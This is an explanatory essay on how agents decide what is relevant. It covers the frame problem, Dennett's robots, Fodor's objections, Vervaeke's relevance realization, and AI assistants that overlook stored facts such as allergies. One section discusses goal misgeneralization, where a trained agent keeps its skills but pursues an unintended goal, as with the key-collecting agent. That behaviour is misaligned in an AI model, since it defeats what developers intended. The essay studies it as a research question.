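# Salience and relevance in goal-directed agents: how an agent decides what matters, and whether that can go wrong separately from its goals

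## What does it mean for an agent to know what matters?

An agent is anything that acts to achieve a goal, including people, animals and some computer programs. In current AI, the word usually has a narrower meaning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can carry out complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment to pursue goals, with little or no human oversight. Existing AI agents write software, search the web and buy things online.

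To choose well, an agent needs a model of the world that it can use to predict the results of each action it might take. Working out these predictions takes time, which is always limited, so much of the agent's success depends on which facts and options it considers.

### Why an agent cannot examine everything

Suppose an agent has 30 possible moves at each step and wants to plan 10 steps ahead. There are 30^10 sequences, or about 6 × 10^14. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need almost seven days. Planning 12 steps ahead multiplies the count by 900, so the same computer would need about 17 years. Outside board games, 30 is a low number of options. Someone arranging a dinner can contact any of several hundred restaurants, about any evening, in any order.

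The number of combinations of facts to check grows in a similar way. Notes often matter only in combination (a colleague has an allergy, and that colleague is coming on Thursday), so an assistant with 1,000 stored notes about its user can't rely on checking them one at a time. A thousand notes make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, and the assistant would have to repeat the check for every plan it considered.

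An agent in a rich world has to ignore nearly everything without first examining it. Philosophers call this difficulty the wide version of the "frame problem", which began as a puzzle in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* asks how people manage to decide "without having explicitly to consider all that is not relevant".

### Relevance and salience

Relevance is how much a fact or feature should affect an agent's decision, given the agent's goal and situation. Salience is how strongly it does affect a particular agent's processing at a particular moment, whether or not it should. Neither word implies consciousness. An agent "notices" a fact, in this sense, if the fact changes what the agent computes.

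The same event can be relevant in different ways to different goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard. The important consequence is that the cup is now within reach of the teapot if the robot is making tea, or that a patch of shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard.

Relevance also changes with the situation. *TurnFlow* (2026), a test of how well AI agents keep track of a user's changing circumstances, includes a conversation about planning a group dinner. One guest, Tom, is allergic to shellfish, but he cancels partway through the planning. He still has the allergy, but it no longer matters for the menu. The AI model DeepSeek-V4-Pro dropped it from the list of constraints, while Qwen-3-30B still listed it against a clam dish in its final review. The dish did need a warning, but because another guest was a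 strict Jain vegetarian, not because of Tom's allergy.

Relevance comes in degrees. In *PersEvalBench*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) studied how assistants should use what they know about a user. For each request, they labeled every known fact as one the reply should ignore, may take guidance from, or must satisfy. To check whether these labels have definite answers, they asked two people to label a sample of 100 scenarios without seeing the official labels. After the pair's disagreements were adjudicated, 86.3% of their labels matched the official ones. People seem to agree about relevance most of the time, at least for everyday requests, though there is some room for real dispute.

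"Salience" has a narrower meaning in vision research. *Terms of debate* (Liesefeld, Lamy and colleagues, 2024), a glossary by 21 attention researchers, reserves the word for how much something stands out visually, as a red diamond does among green ones. It uses "priority" for the combined effect of appearance, current goals and past experience. Salience as defined above is closer to "priority", and it also covers things like calendar notes, where appearance hardly matters.

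Even in vision, what stands out can differ from what gets a response. *Attention*, a taxonomy of the word's many uses, gives the example of a gorilla at a basketball game, which would normally be very hard to miss but can go unnoticed by people concentrating on the ball. The opposite happens in schizophrenia, where unimportant things can feel urgent.

An agent's salience function is whatever in the agent maps a situation to the features and options the agent then processes. It may be spread over many parts of the agent, including parts that nobody designed for the purpose.

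### The overlooked allergy

Suppose an assistant agent is asked to book a team dinner. It can read the company calendar, search the web and make reservations. The calendar contains an old note that one colleague has a severe nut allergy. The agent books a restaurant that puts ground nuts in most of its sauces.

This could have happened in two different ways. The agent may have been trying to find a dinner that everyone could eat safely but overlooked the note, in which case it would have chosen somewhere else if it had considered the allergy. Or it may have noticed the note and given it no weight, because it wanted a quick, cheap booking and did not care about a colleague's health.

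Some made-up numbers show how alike the two cases look. Say the agent scores each restaurant as

score = c − w × p

where *c* is convenience, *p* is the agent's estimate of the chance of an allergic reaction, and *w* is the weight it puts on avoiding one. The restaurant with the nut sauces has a convenience of 9, and a safe grill nearby has 7. An agent that has taken in the note and cares about it might use *p* = 0.2 and *w* = 100. The nut restaurant then scores −11, and the agent books the grill. If the note never registered, *p* is 0 and the nut restaurant scores 9. If the agent does not care, *w* is 0 and the nut restaurant again scores 9. The agent makes the same booking by the same margin, and the booking alone does not reveal which number was zero.

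- A **salience failure** is a bad decision that arises because the agent ignored a relevant feature, or because an irrelevant one took over, while the goal was sound.
- A **goal failure** is a bad decision that arises because the agent noticed what mattered and pursued something else.

In these definitions, an agent's goal is what its choices tend to bring about among the options and outcomes it considers. The definitions leave out what the agent doesn't consider because, if it never thought of phoning the restaurant to ask about nuts, its failure to phone is no evidence that it preferred not to.

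The two failures need different fixes. Putting the allergy at the top of the request would fix the salience failure but not the goal failure.

Real assistants make a very similar mistake. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du et al., 2026) tested assistants with long-term memory, which keep notes from past conversations. When a new request arrives, a search component picks out the notes that most resemble it and passes them to the model that writes the answer. In one test, the simulated user had mentioned a tree-nut allergy. The assistant recalled the allergy correctly when asked about it, but when asked for macarons it recommended them, although standard macarons contain almond flour. The allergy note and the request share no words or topic and are connected by a fact about baking. The model knew that fact, but the search chose the notes before the model saw any of them.

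The full test has 125 tasks of this kind, and its design separates three explanations for a wrong answer:

- **The assistant never stored the fact.** Direct questions mostly ruled this out. The six memory systems recalled the facts in 76% to 100% of cases, depending on the system and its settings.
- **The model lacked the linking knowledge.** When the researchers placed the fact in view alongside the request, the model (GPT-5-mini) answered 84.0% of the requests correctly.
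- **The fact was in storage but never came up.** When the search had to find the fact, no version of the system got more than 16.0% right.

GPT-5-mini also judged the answers, which may have inflated the scores. But this would affect both sides of the comparison, and it is very unlikely to have produced a gap of 68 percentage points. A difference in goals cannot explain the gap either, because both sides used the same model. This is a very clear example of a salience failure, but it came from a search tool attached to the model, so the result doesn't show whether a model on its own would fail in the same way.

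Some cases are harder to classify, such as what Liu and colleagues call underweighting, where an agent gives a fact too little influence rather than leaving it out completely. An agent that underweights the allergy has noticed it to some extent, so either definition might apply. A reasonable test is to vary how the fact appears. If the agent gives it full weight at the top of a request but very little in an old calendar entry, the problem is salience. If the weight stays low however plainly the fact appears, the problem is more likely the goal.

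### How an AI system gets its goals

Engineers do not write most of a modern AI system's behaviour by hand. The system is usually a neural network, a large set of simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections ("weights") determine what it does. Training adjusts the weights. The standard method, gradient descent, starts from a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For each weight, the method works out how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and then it moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

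new weight = old weight − (step size) × (slope of the loss for that weight)

Developers repeat this over an enormous number of examples. A language model is a network trained this way on large amounts of text, typically by predicting what comes next. It can then write, translate or summarise. Most language models contain an "attention mechanism", which lets the network draw more heavily on some parts of its input than on others.

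In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Many of these systems also learn a value function, an estimate of the future reward that follows from a situation or action. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount of 10% per step, a reward of 10 that is three steps away adds 7.29 to the estimate. A good value function greatly reduces search, because the agent can judge a situation without playing out every sequence that might follow.

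The goal a system ends up with can differ from the reward it was trained on. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which required a key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was a good policy. In the test, keys outnumbered boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

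A difference like this between the situations an agent trained on and those it later meets is called a distribution shift. If the dinner agent's training requests always listed allergies in a form, for example, it might never have learned to look for them in a calendar.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) gave the name "goal misgeneralization" to cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and argued that such failures can happen even when the developers correctly specify what they want.

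Alignment is the attempt to prevent this sort of outcome. Bengio and colleagues define it as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. Neither definition refers to what a system notices.

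### Two open questions

"Salience failure" and "goal failure" are not established terms in AI research. The closest published distinction is between goal misgeneralization and what Ngo and colleagues call capability misgeneralization, where a system acts incompetently in a new setting. They separate the two because measures that normally help a system generalise may be useless or harmful if it is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

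It is unclear whether the dinner agent's failure is incompetence or goal misgeneralization. Its goal was a safe dinner and it failed to achieve that, which sounds like incompetence. But Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour, as when a system has the capabilities needed for the intended goal but acts in a way that is consistent with some other goal. An agent that can read a calendar, knows what nuts do to people with allergies, and still misses every note about an allergy might well meet that definition. Langosco and colleagues also note that goal misgeneralization resembles the errors image classifiers and similar models make when they rely on unreliable features, and those errors depend partly on what a system has learned to notice.

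Two questions remain. The first is whether salience is a separate alignment target, meaning a property that developers must work on directly because getting other properties right does not secure it. The second is whether salience can fail in ways that neither a bad goal nor a lack of ability explains. The answer could be no to the first and yes to the second, because such failures might still disappear as systems become more capable and their goals improve.

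## What was the frame problem, and which part of it has been solved?

Early AI researchers tried to build agents that reasoned in formal logic. A programmer wrote facts about the world as logical sentences (axioms), and the program deduced from them what each possible action would do. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two pioneers of this approach, tried to prove that a person who looks up a friend's number in the phone book and dials it will get to talk to the friend. The proof failed because nothing in the axioms implied that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

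McCarthy and Hayes coined the name "frame problem" for the technical problem of stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything it doesn't affect. Philosophers later used the same name for the relevance problem, the much wider question of how an agent finds what is relevant without first examining everything. Logicians have more or less solved the technical problem, but people still disagree about the relevance problem, and some argue that no algorithm could solve it.

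### Painting and moving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the technical problem with two axioms about the effects of actions:

- After Paint(x, c), Colour(x, c) is true.
- After Move(x, p), Position(x, p) is true.

Suppose object A is red and in the house. A robot paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. A person would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but a program with these axioms can deduce only that A is in the garden, because the axioms don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

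The obvious remedy is to add "frame axioms", which state the non-effects:

- If Colour(x, c) is true, it stays true after Move(x, p).
- If Position(x, p) is true, it stays true after Paint(x, c).

The program can now reach the right answer, but because most actions leave most properties unchanged, a world with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N frame axioms. If a household robot has 100 actions and 500 properties to track, and each action changes five properties, the programmer needs 500 axioms for the changes and 100 × 495 = 49,500 for the non-changes. Brachman and Levesque (2005) put the number of frame axioms at about twice M × N, since each non-change needs one axiom for when the property is true and another for when it is false. The robot would then need 99,000, and every new action would add another 990. Most of these axioms would be absurdly obvious, such as Brachman and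 Levesque's example that electing a new Prime Minister of Canada does not change an object's colour.

### The rule that things stay as they are

People seem to need only one default rule, that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is some reason to think otherwise. Classical logic cannot express this rule because it is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Suppose the program has inferred that A is still red after a move, and is then given the fact that the move ended in a pot of blue paint. The new fact should cancel the old conclusion, but in classical logic the old conclusion stays and the program now has a contradiction. The programmer could write this exception into the rule beforehand, but would have to think of it and every other exception in advance.

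From about 1980, researchers developed "non-monotonic" logics, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. McCarthy's version, circumscription, uses the interpretations of the facts that contain as few abnormal events as possible.

The Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1986, showed that this was not enough. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, describes it clearly. Fred is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and then fires it at Fred. The program assumes by default that living things stay alive and that loaded guns stay loaded. There are two ways to fit the story to these defaults:

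- The gun stays loaded during the wait, and Fred dies. This breaks the default about living things.
- The gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, and Fred survives. This breaks the default about guns.

Each version has one exception, so limiting the number of exceptions does not favor the first. Some researchers proposed settling the earlier default first, which keeps the gun loaded because the wait comes before the shot. Others proposed allowing an exception only where the program's information gives some reason to expect one. This allows the death, because a gunshot is a reason to expect it, but does not allow the gun to unload itself during the wait.

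### Reiter's solution

In 1991 Raymond Reiter published a solution that stayed within classical logic. It built on an earlier idea of Andrew Haas, which Lenhart Schubert describes in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*. Haas stated which actions could produce a given change, instead of stating what each action leaves unchanged. For example, if a robot was holding an object and no longer is, it must have put the object down.

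Reiter's version has one "successor-state axiom" for each property. With *s* for a situation and do(a, s) for the situation that follows when an agent performs action *a* in *s*, the axiom for colour is:

Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ≡ a = Paint(x, c) ∨ [Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d (d ≠ c ∧ a = Paint(x, d))]

In words, an object has colour *c* after an action if and only if the action painted it *c*, or it was already *c* and the action did not paint it a different colour.

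This gives the right answer for object A. After Paint(A, Blue), the first half of the axiom makes A blue, and A is no longer red because the action painted it another colour. After Move(A, Garden), the second half applies: A was blue, and moving is not painting, so A is still blue. (The program also needs to know that Move and Paint are different actions, and that red and blue are different colours.)

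The household robot now needs 500 axioms, one per property, and these cover both what changes and what stays the same. Adding an action that changes five properties requires editing five axioms. This approach also solves the Yale shooting problem. A gun is loaded after an action if the action loaded it, or if it was already loaded and the action did not fire or unload it. Waiting does neither, so the gun is still loaded when someone fires it, and Fred dies.

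The drawback comes from the words "if and only if", which make the colour axiom imply that painting is the only thing that ever changes a colour. This is false if there are open paint pots in the garden, or if the sun fades things. Lormand calls such assumptions "hugely and implausibly bold", because they require the designer to know every possible cause of a given effect. The designer of a warehouse program with a fixed list of actions might well know them all, but this is much less likely for a real garden.

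Some technical work also remained. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, accepted that successor-state axioms solve the problem of writing down what doesn't change, but distinguished this from the "inferential" problem of reasoning with those axioms. To compute the full state of the world after each of 10 actions, a program may have to apply 500 axioms 10 times, mostly to confirm that things haven't changed. Other researchers had to deal with simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects. Several methods now work well enough for logic-based AI, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

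The frame problem seems to have been solved, but only in a fairly narrow sense. In *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), McCarthy defined it as the problem of how to give rules for the effects of actions without having to state everything that doesn't change. Reiter's axioms do that, but they can be written only after somebody has decided which properties to represent and which actions affect them. The relevance problem begins with those decisions.

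### Dennett's three robots

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the relevance problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but it does not work out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

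The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off as it starts on a proof about the number of times the wheels will turn. The third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off again while R2D1 is still outside the room, adding thousands of implications to the list of things to ignore.

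R1 had a sound goal and the right fact in memory, but the fact never influenced its plan. This is a salience failure, much like that of the assistant that knew about a nut allergy and recommended macarons. R1D1 and R2D1 would have found the problem eventually, but they ran out of time.

Dennett's robots would have failed even if they had known more. He asks the reader to suppose that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions. It knows there is a 0.999996 chance of no live elephants in the room, and a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves. It still has to find the fact about the bomb among all the irrelevant facts like the one about elephants. Dennett therefore denies that the frame problem is just the old problem of how to learn about the future from experience.

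Rules about relevance do not help a purely deductive program either. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who pointed out that adding an axiom to a logical system can only add conclusions. A program with axioms about relevance will, like R2D1, still derive all the useless conclusions and then derive more about how irrelevant they are.

Minsky and Roger Schank proposed instead to store stereotypes of common situations. An agent with a stereotype for restaurants would expect a menu and a bill, and pay attention mainly to departures from the pattern. Dennett thought this worked quite well as long as events fit the stereotype. When they didn't, the programs carried on rigidly, as some insects do, until a designer added another patch. Researchers have since tried puzzles in the style of Dennett's story on language models, which nobody programs with stereotypes by hand.

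### Letting sleeping dogs lie

Most practical programs avoid R1D1's mistake with what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. After an action, the program updates the facts that the action is known to change and leaves the rest of its memory alone, so it does no reasoning about the walls.

This is quick, but it misses side effects that nobody listed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and updates the cup's location. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but the robot's memory still places it in the cupboard. A programmer can add a rule that contents move with their containers, and this would have saved R1 if the rule also covered wagons. But there will be other side effects that the rule doesn't cover.

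McDermott's defence was that people make such mistakes too. Novice chess players often overlook consequences they have enough information to work out. If people can be intelligent despite these errors, it seems unfair to demand that a robot avoid them all.

### Fodor's case that anything might matter

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the difficulty went much deeper. He called mental processes "encapsulated" if they can draw on only a limited stock of information. Early vision, for instance, seems to work largely without using a person's general beliefs. But he argued that when people decide what to believe or do, no limit fixed in advance can separate the facts that might matter from those that can't, just as a scientist can't say in advance which discoveries will bear on a theory. For example, a football match may turn out to matter to a dinner booking because the stadium is next to the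 restaurant and the match ends at eight.

An agent has to decide when to stop checking. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He believed a computer would have to search far too many beliefs, and concluded that nobody knows how to explain general human reasoning as computation.

Some AI researchers were unimpressed. Hayes retorted that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". This was a fair comment on the technical problem, but it doesn't answer Fodor's question. There have been several more serious attempts to answer it.

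**A large memory can be quick to search.** Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, point out that a sorted index lets a computer find one item among *n* in roughly log₂ *n* steps, or about 30 steps for a billion items. They also consider the design of Dennett's robots absurd, because the robots go through implications one by one. Fodor's argument from the number of an agent's beliefs is therefore much weaker than he supposed.

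But an index helps only if the agent knows what to look up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", but this doesn't explain how anyone could work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant in the first place. Likewise, the request for macarons failed because nothing in it pointed the search to the allergy note.

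**Nobody uses all the relevant evidence.** Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, describe someone choosing what to cook Granny for dinner. She likes Italian food and often praises a restaurant known for its osso buco, so the cook chooses osso buco, forgetting that she once complained about the quality of veal these days. This is an ordinary way to decide, and it leaves out relevant evidence. They conclude that Fodor was asking how people manage to take all the relevant evidence into account, when in fact people don't.

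Steven Pinker argues in *So How Does the Mind Work?* that Fodor confused everyday common sense with what scientists have achieved together over thousands of years. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*, a 2008 dissertation, traces Fodor's argument to a standard of rationality that is impossible to satisfy.

**Sperber and Wilson also propose a rule for when to stop thinking.** They define information as more relevant the more it affects a person's beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. "You have won $500" is therefore more relevant than a logically equivalent sentence that takes some arithmetic to decipher. (Relevance in the sense of how much a fact should affect a decision does not depend on wording.) At any time, several lines of thought compete for a person's attention. The mind can put more effort into those whose results are improving and drop those whose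 results are tailing off, without calculating the total value of any of them.

This is a reasonable answer to Hamlet's problem, though Sperber and Wilson acknowledge that it will cut off some lines of thought that would have been useful later. It also works only on thoughts that have already started.

The philosopher Richard Samuels has argued that a process doesn't need Fodor's encapsulation to be practical. It could have access to everything the agent knows and still be quick if it uses only a little of that knowledge each time. Rules of thumb could pick out a small set of facts that usually includes many of the relevant ones. Samuels also suggested that people probably fail in exactly the cases where success would require consulting too many of their beliefs, as one would expect if the mind is a computer with limited resources.

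Fodor objected to all such proposals on the grounds that a rule of thumb limits what the agent will consider, and their supporters must explain how that limit is set. This is a good objection. An assistant that reads only its three newest notes is very fast, but it will miss most allergies. Limiting the amount of information is easy, and it doesn't explain why the information that gets through is so often useful.

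Sperber and Wilson offer a partial explanation. People notice sudden noises, moving objects and faces because, on average, such things have mattered to humans. Their memories also group facts that tend to be useful at the same time, so the sight of a snake brings up beliefs about snakes. On this view, the boundary comes from evolution and learning, which explains why it works well in familiar conditions but gives no reason to expect it to work equally well in new ones. The same should hold for an AI system whose boundary comes from training.

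### Many processes at once

Shanahan and Baars think Fodor went wrong by picturing a single central process that has to choose what to look up. Their alternative is based on global workspace theory, which Baars developed as a theory of consciousness. In this theory, many specialist processes run in parallel in the brain and compete for access to a shared workspace. The workspace then broadcasts the winner's information to all the others, which may respond with information of their own.

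Their example is an inkblot that looks like an elephant. A central process might have to check whether it looks like a face, then a butterfly, and so on. In the workspace model, a process that constantly checks for elephant shapes responds to the blot and offers its match as a candidate, so no central process has to consider elephants first.

As evidence, Shanahan and Baars cite brain imaging in which words that people saw consciously activated large parts of the brain, while words masked from awareness activated only visual word areas. This supports the idea that the brain broadcasts some information widely, but it doesn't show that the information is the right information.

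Shanahan and Baars also look at computer models of analogy, since a useful analogy can connect subjects that seemed unrelated. One model, MAC/FAC, first compares the current problem with every stored case using a crude, fast test, then examines the few best matches carefully. Another, ARCS, has a worst-case running time that grows with the square of the number of stored cases, so 10 times as many cases could take 100 times as long. Shanahan and Baars admit that ARCS gives their case only modest support.

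The two-stage method shows that an agent can sometimes look quickly at everything it knows, as long as it does not examine everything closely or in every combination, so the common claim that it never can is exaggerated. But the quick look has to pick out what is relevant. In the workspace model, each specialist could rate its own relevance, and the highest rating would win. A specialist for allergies would then need to respond strongly to the word "macaron", and the architecture alone does not explain how it would come to do so. It probably has to learn this, as the elephant process had to learn about elephants.

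### Fridgeons

Fodor also questioned the default rule that actions leave most things unchanged. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so switching the fridge off changes a property of every particle in the universe. The rule therefore holds only for a sensible choice of properties, and Fodor wanted to know what makes a choice sensible.

One short axiom can describe the effect of the switch on all fridgeons, so they are not a problem for logic. Sperber and Wilson argue that no sane agent would bother with them because nothing follows from being a fridgeon. Refrigerated food, however, keeps longer and tastes different, and these facts have further consequences. An agent that values useful conclusions will therefore keep the concept of refrigeration and ignore fridgeons. Sperber and Wilson concede that people can also build rich systems of inference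 around useless concepts, as in astrology.

This deals with fridgeons well enough, but a more practical version of the worry is that an agent can consider only the properties it can represent. A robot with no concept of an allergen could inspect every ingredient in a kitchen and still miss the danger.

### Dreyfus's regress of contexts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to the natural proposal of giving an agent separate rules for each context, such as one set for making tea and another for cleaning the cupboard. He argued that the agent must first recognise which context it is in from features of the situation, but that which features are relevant depends on some wider context, which it must also recognise. He called this "a regress of contexts".

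Defenders of classical AI replied that the regress has to stop somewhere. It could stop, for example, at a few fixed cues that trigger each set of rules directly. A kettle on the stove could trigger the rules for making tea, without the system first working out why kettles matter. Simple organisms and many successful programs work this way. But fixed cues can mislead, since the kettle might be on the stove because someone is about to clean it.

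Dreyfus made this complaint about a new generation of robots that Rodney Brooks built without a central store of sentences. The robots reacted directly to their surroundings and so avoided the regress, but according to Dreyfus they responded only to fixed features and not to "context or changing significance". He had more hope for models in which past experience shapes how the whole system responds to a situation, so he was now asking for better learning rather than better rules.

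### Which arguments apply to every agent

Only systems that reason by deduction from stored sentences need frame axioms or face Minsky's objection to axioms about relevance. A neural network has no list of axioms, so it doesn't need the 49,500 extra ones. Dreyfus's regress arises only if the agent must consult a rule to find out which features matter before it can respond to them. A trained network can respond to many features at once without that step.

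The relevance problem can also arise in systems that don't store facts as sentences. Shanahan and Baars report an argument that it is "equally an issue" for neural networks if these can recombine ideas freely, as people do when they understand both "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". A simpler reason is that the number of possible combinations of facts is just as large in any format, and a network has too little computation for each decision to work through the consequences of every combination.

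People manage without meeting Fodor's demand that a rational agent use all the relevant evidence, so other agents can too. But his question about the boundary is a problem for any limited agent, which has to leave most combinations of facts unexamined and can't be sure they are irrelevant without examining them. An agent with a sound goal can therefore still overlook something that matters. How often it does depends on how well its boundary suits its situation, whether that boundary came from a designer, evolution or training.

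## What is the theory of relevance realization, and does it explain how relevance is found?

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and his colleagues use the name "relevance realization" for the process by which an agent comes to treat some things as relevant and ignore the rest. In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) argued that the need to explain this process arises throughout cognitive science, and offered "the beginnings of a theory".

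The central idea of relevance realization is that an agent doesn't need a rule for what is relevant. Opposed tendencies inside the agent pull its attention in different directions, and the balance between them shifts as the situation changes. This is a good account of how an agent might divide its effort, but a much weaker explanation of how the agent recognises a relevant fact.

### Why there is no list of relevant things

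Vervaeke and Ferraro (2013), in *Relevance, Meaning and the Cognitive Science of Wisdom*, argue that there can be no scientific theory of relevance. A science has to study things with enough in common that findings about some apply to the others. There is no science of things that happen on Tuesday (an example they take from Fodor), because knowing that a wedding and an earthquake both happened on a Tuesday doesn't help anyone predict what will happen next Tuesday. Relevant things have just as little in common. A fact can also stop being relevant from one minute to the next, as Tom's shellfish allergy did when he cancelled dinner.

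Vervaeke and Ferraro compare relevance to fitness in evolution. No trait makes a creature fit in every environment, since thick fur helps in the Arctic but not in a desert. The theory of natural selection still explains how creatures come to suit whatever environment they live in. Vervaeke and Ferraro likewise think there can be a theory of relevance realization even though there can't be one of relevance. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, add that a creature is fit only compared with its rivals in a particular place, and a fact is relevant only compared with other facts in a particular situation.

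This argument rules out a fixed list of relevant features, but the claim of "no theory of relevance" seems too strong. Biologists can measure fitness and define it in general terms, roughly as the expected number of surviving offspring. Relevance can have a general definition too, even if relevant facts have little else in common.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that natural selection doesn't require anything to judge which creatures are fit, because unfit creatures simply leave fewer offspring. In an agent, something internal has to do the selecting, often within seconds and before the agent knows how its decision will turn out.

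### Seeing a problem the wrong way

Relevance realization includes choosing how to think about a problem. Vervaeke and Ferraro illustrate this with a chessboard puzzle. Thirty-two dominoes, each the size of two squares, can easily cover the board's 64 squares. If someone removes two diagonally opposite corner squares, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62?

Most people try one arrangement after another and eventually suspect that it's impossible, but can't prove it. The proof is short. Every domino covers one black square and one white square, but removing two diagonally opposite corners, which have the same colour, leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

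The colours were in plain sight, and the people who failed wanted to solve the puzzle, so a bad goal can hardly explain this salience failure. General advice doesn't seem to help much either. In another puzzle, people must join nine dots arranged in a square using four connected straight lines, which is possible only if the lines extend beyond the square. In 1981, the psychologists Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people to go outside the box, but according to Vervaeke and Ferraro, this had very little effect.

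### Opponent processing

The main mechanism in the theory is "opponent processing", in which two systems with opposite tendencies share control of something. Vervaeke gives the example of the autonomic nervous system in a lecture transcribed in Petersonsphere's *Ep. 31 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*. One branch prepares the body for action, for instance by raising the heart rate, and the other slows the heart and favours rest. Their opposing effects set the level of arousal as circumstances change, so neither branch has to calculate the right level.

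For thinking, Vervaeke proposes that the main opposition is between efficiency and resilience. A restaurant that employs exactly as many cooks as a normal evening requires is efficient, but it is in trouble when one of them calls in sick. Jaeger and colleagues list three trade-offs that fall under this one:

- An agent can rely on general-purpose methods or special-purpose ones. A general method is cheap because the agent uses it constantly. A special one sits idle most of the time, but it can handle cases that defeat the general method. The assistant that recommended macarons to someone with a nut allergy had a general search for similar notes, and a separate allergy check for food requests might have saved it.
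- It can exploit a source that is already paying off, or explore others that might be better.
- It can focus its effort on one thing or diversify across several, in case the first turns out badly.

Two opposed tendencies could direct attention without any rule about relevance. Suppose the assistant booking a team dinner can read restaurant reviews, the company calendar and old emails. One tendency is to stay with the current source, and its strength is how much the last item changed the assistant's ranking of restaurants. The other is to switch to the source the assistant has neglected longest, which at first is the calendar. The strength of this second tendency starts at 1 and grows by 1 with each further item from the same source.

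| Item | Pull to stay | Pull to switch |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 8 | 1 |
| Second review | 6 | 2 |
| Third review | 4 | 3 |
| Fourth review | 3 | 4 |
| First calendar entry (nut allergy) | 9 | 1 |

After the fourth review, the pull to switch is stronger, so the assistant opens the calendar. The first entry is the note about a colleague's nut allergy, which changes the ranking a lot, so the assistant keeps reading the calendar. If the first entry had been about a broken printer, the pull to stay would have been 0 and the assistant would have moved on to the emails.

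The pull to switch improves on Sperber and Wilson's rule for when to stop thinking because it starts new thoughts, while their rule works only on thoughts that have already started. That limitation may be part of why Vervaeke and colleagues consider Sperber and Wilson's theory incomplete. A measure of effect for effort favors efficiency and assigns no value to checking a place that probably contains nothing useful.

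But the example depends on two assumptions. The first is that the assistant understood the note when it read it. If it hadn't connected a nut allergy with the sauces on a menu, the note would have scored 0, like the broken printer. The opposed tendencies determine where the assistant looks, but some other part of it has to recognise what it finds.

The second is how fast the pull to switch grows. Suppose it grew by 0.25 per item, starting from 0.25, and the fifth and sixth reviews changed the ranking by 2 and 1. The assistant would switch only after the sixth review, so if it had time for just five items, it would never see the note. If the pull grew faster, the assistant would find the note sooner but waste time on days when the calendar contains nothing useful.

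Jaeger and colleagues describe an agent that continually reassesses which strategies are working and adjusts its priorities. This is a reasonable account of how relevance is found when the agent gets frequent feedback, but it works much less well when a single mistake does serious damage or when nobody tells the agent that it missed something.

### Sand piles and foolishness

Vervaeke and Ferraro think the balance sets itself, because the brain organises itself somewhat as a sand pile does. Falling sand builds a cone until it is too tall for its base. An avalanche then spreads the sand out, and the pile grows again on a wider base. The psychologist David Perkins argues that brain activity likewise settles into a stable pattern, becomes unstable as its input changes, and then reorganises.

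Vervaeke and Ferraro cite evidence that the brain behaves this way at many scales. This behaviour could explain how people switch activities without deciding to, even in the middle of a fast game. But it doesn't explain why they tend to switch to something useful, since sand piles also reorganise and their new shape doesn't have to suit any goal.

The same process can also go wrong. Perkins defines folly as harmful behaviour that neither ignorance nor a lack of intelligence explains, and traces it to self-reinforcing patterns of brain activity. In depression, for example, people can interpret events in a biased way that makes their circumstances seem to confirm the bias. Vervaeke and Ferraro describe foolishness as failing to realize the relevance of facts that a person already knows.

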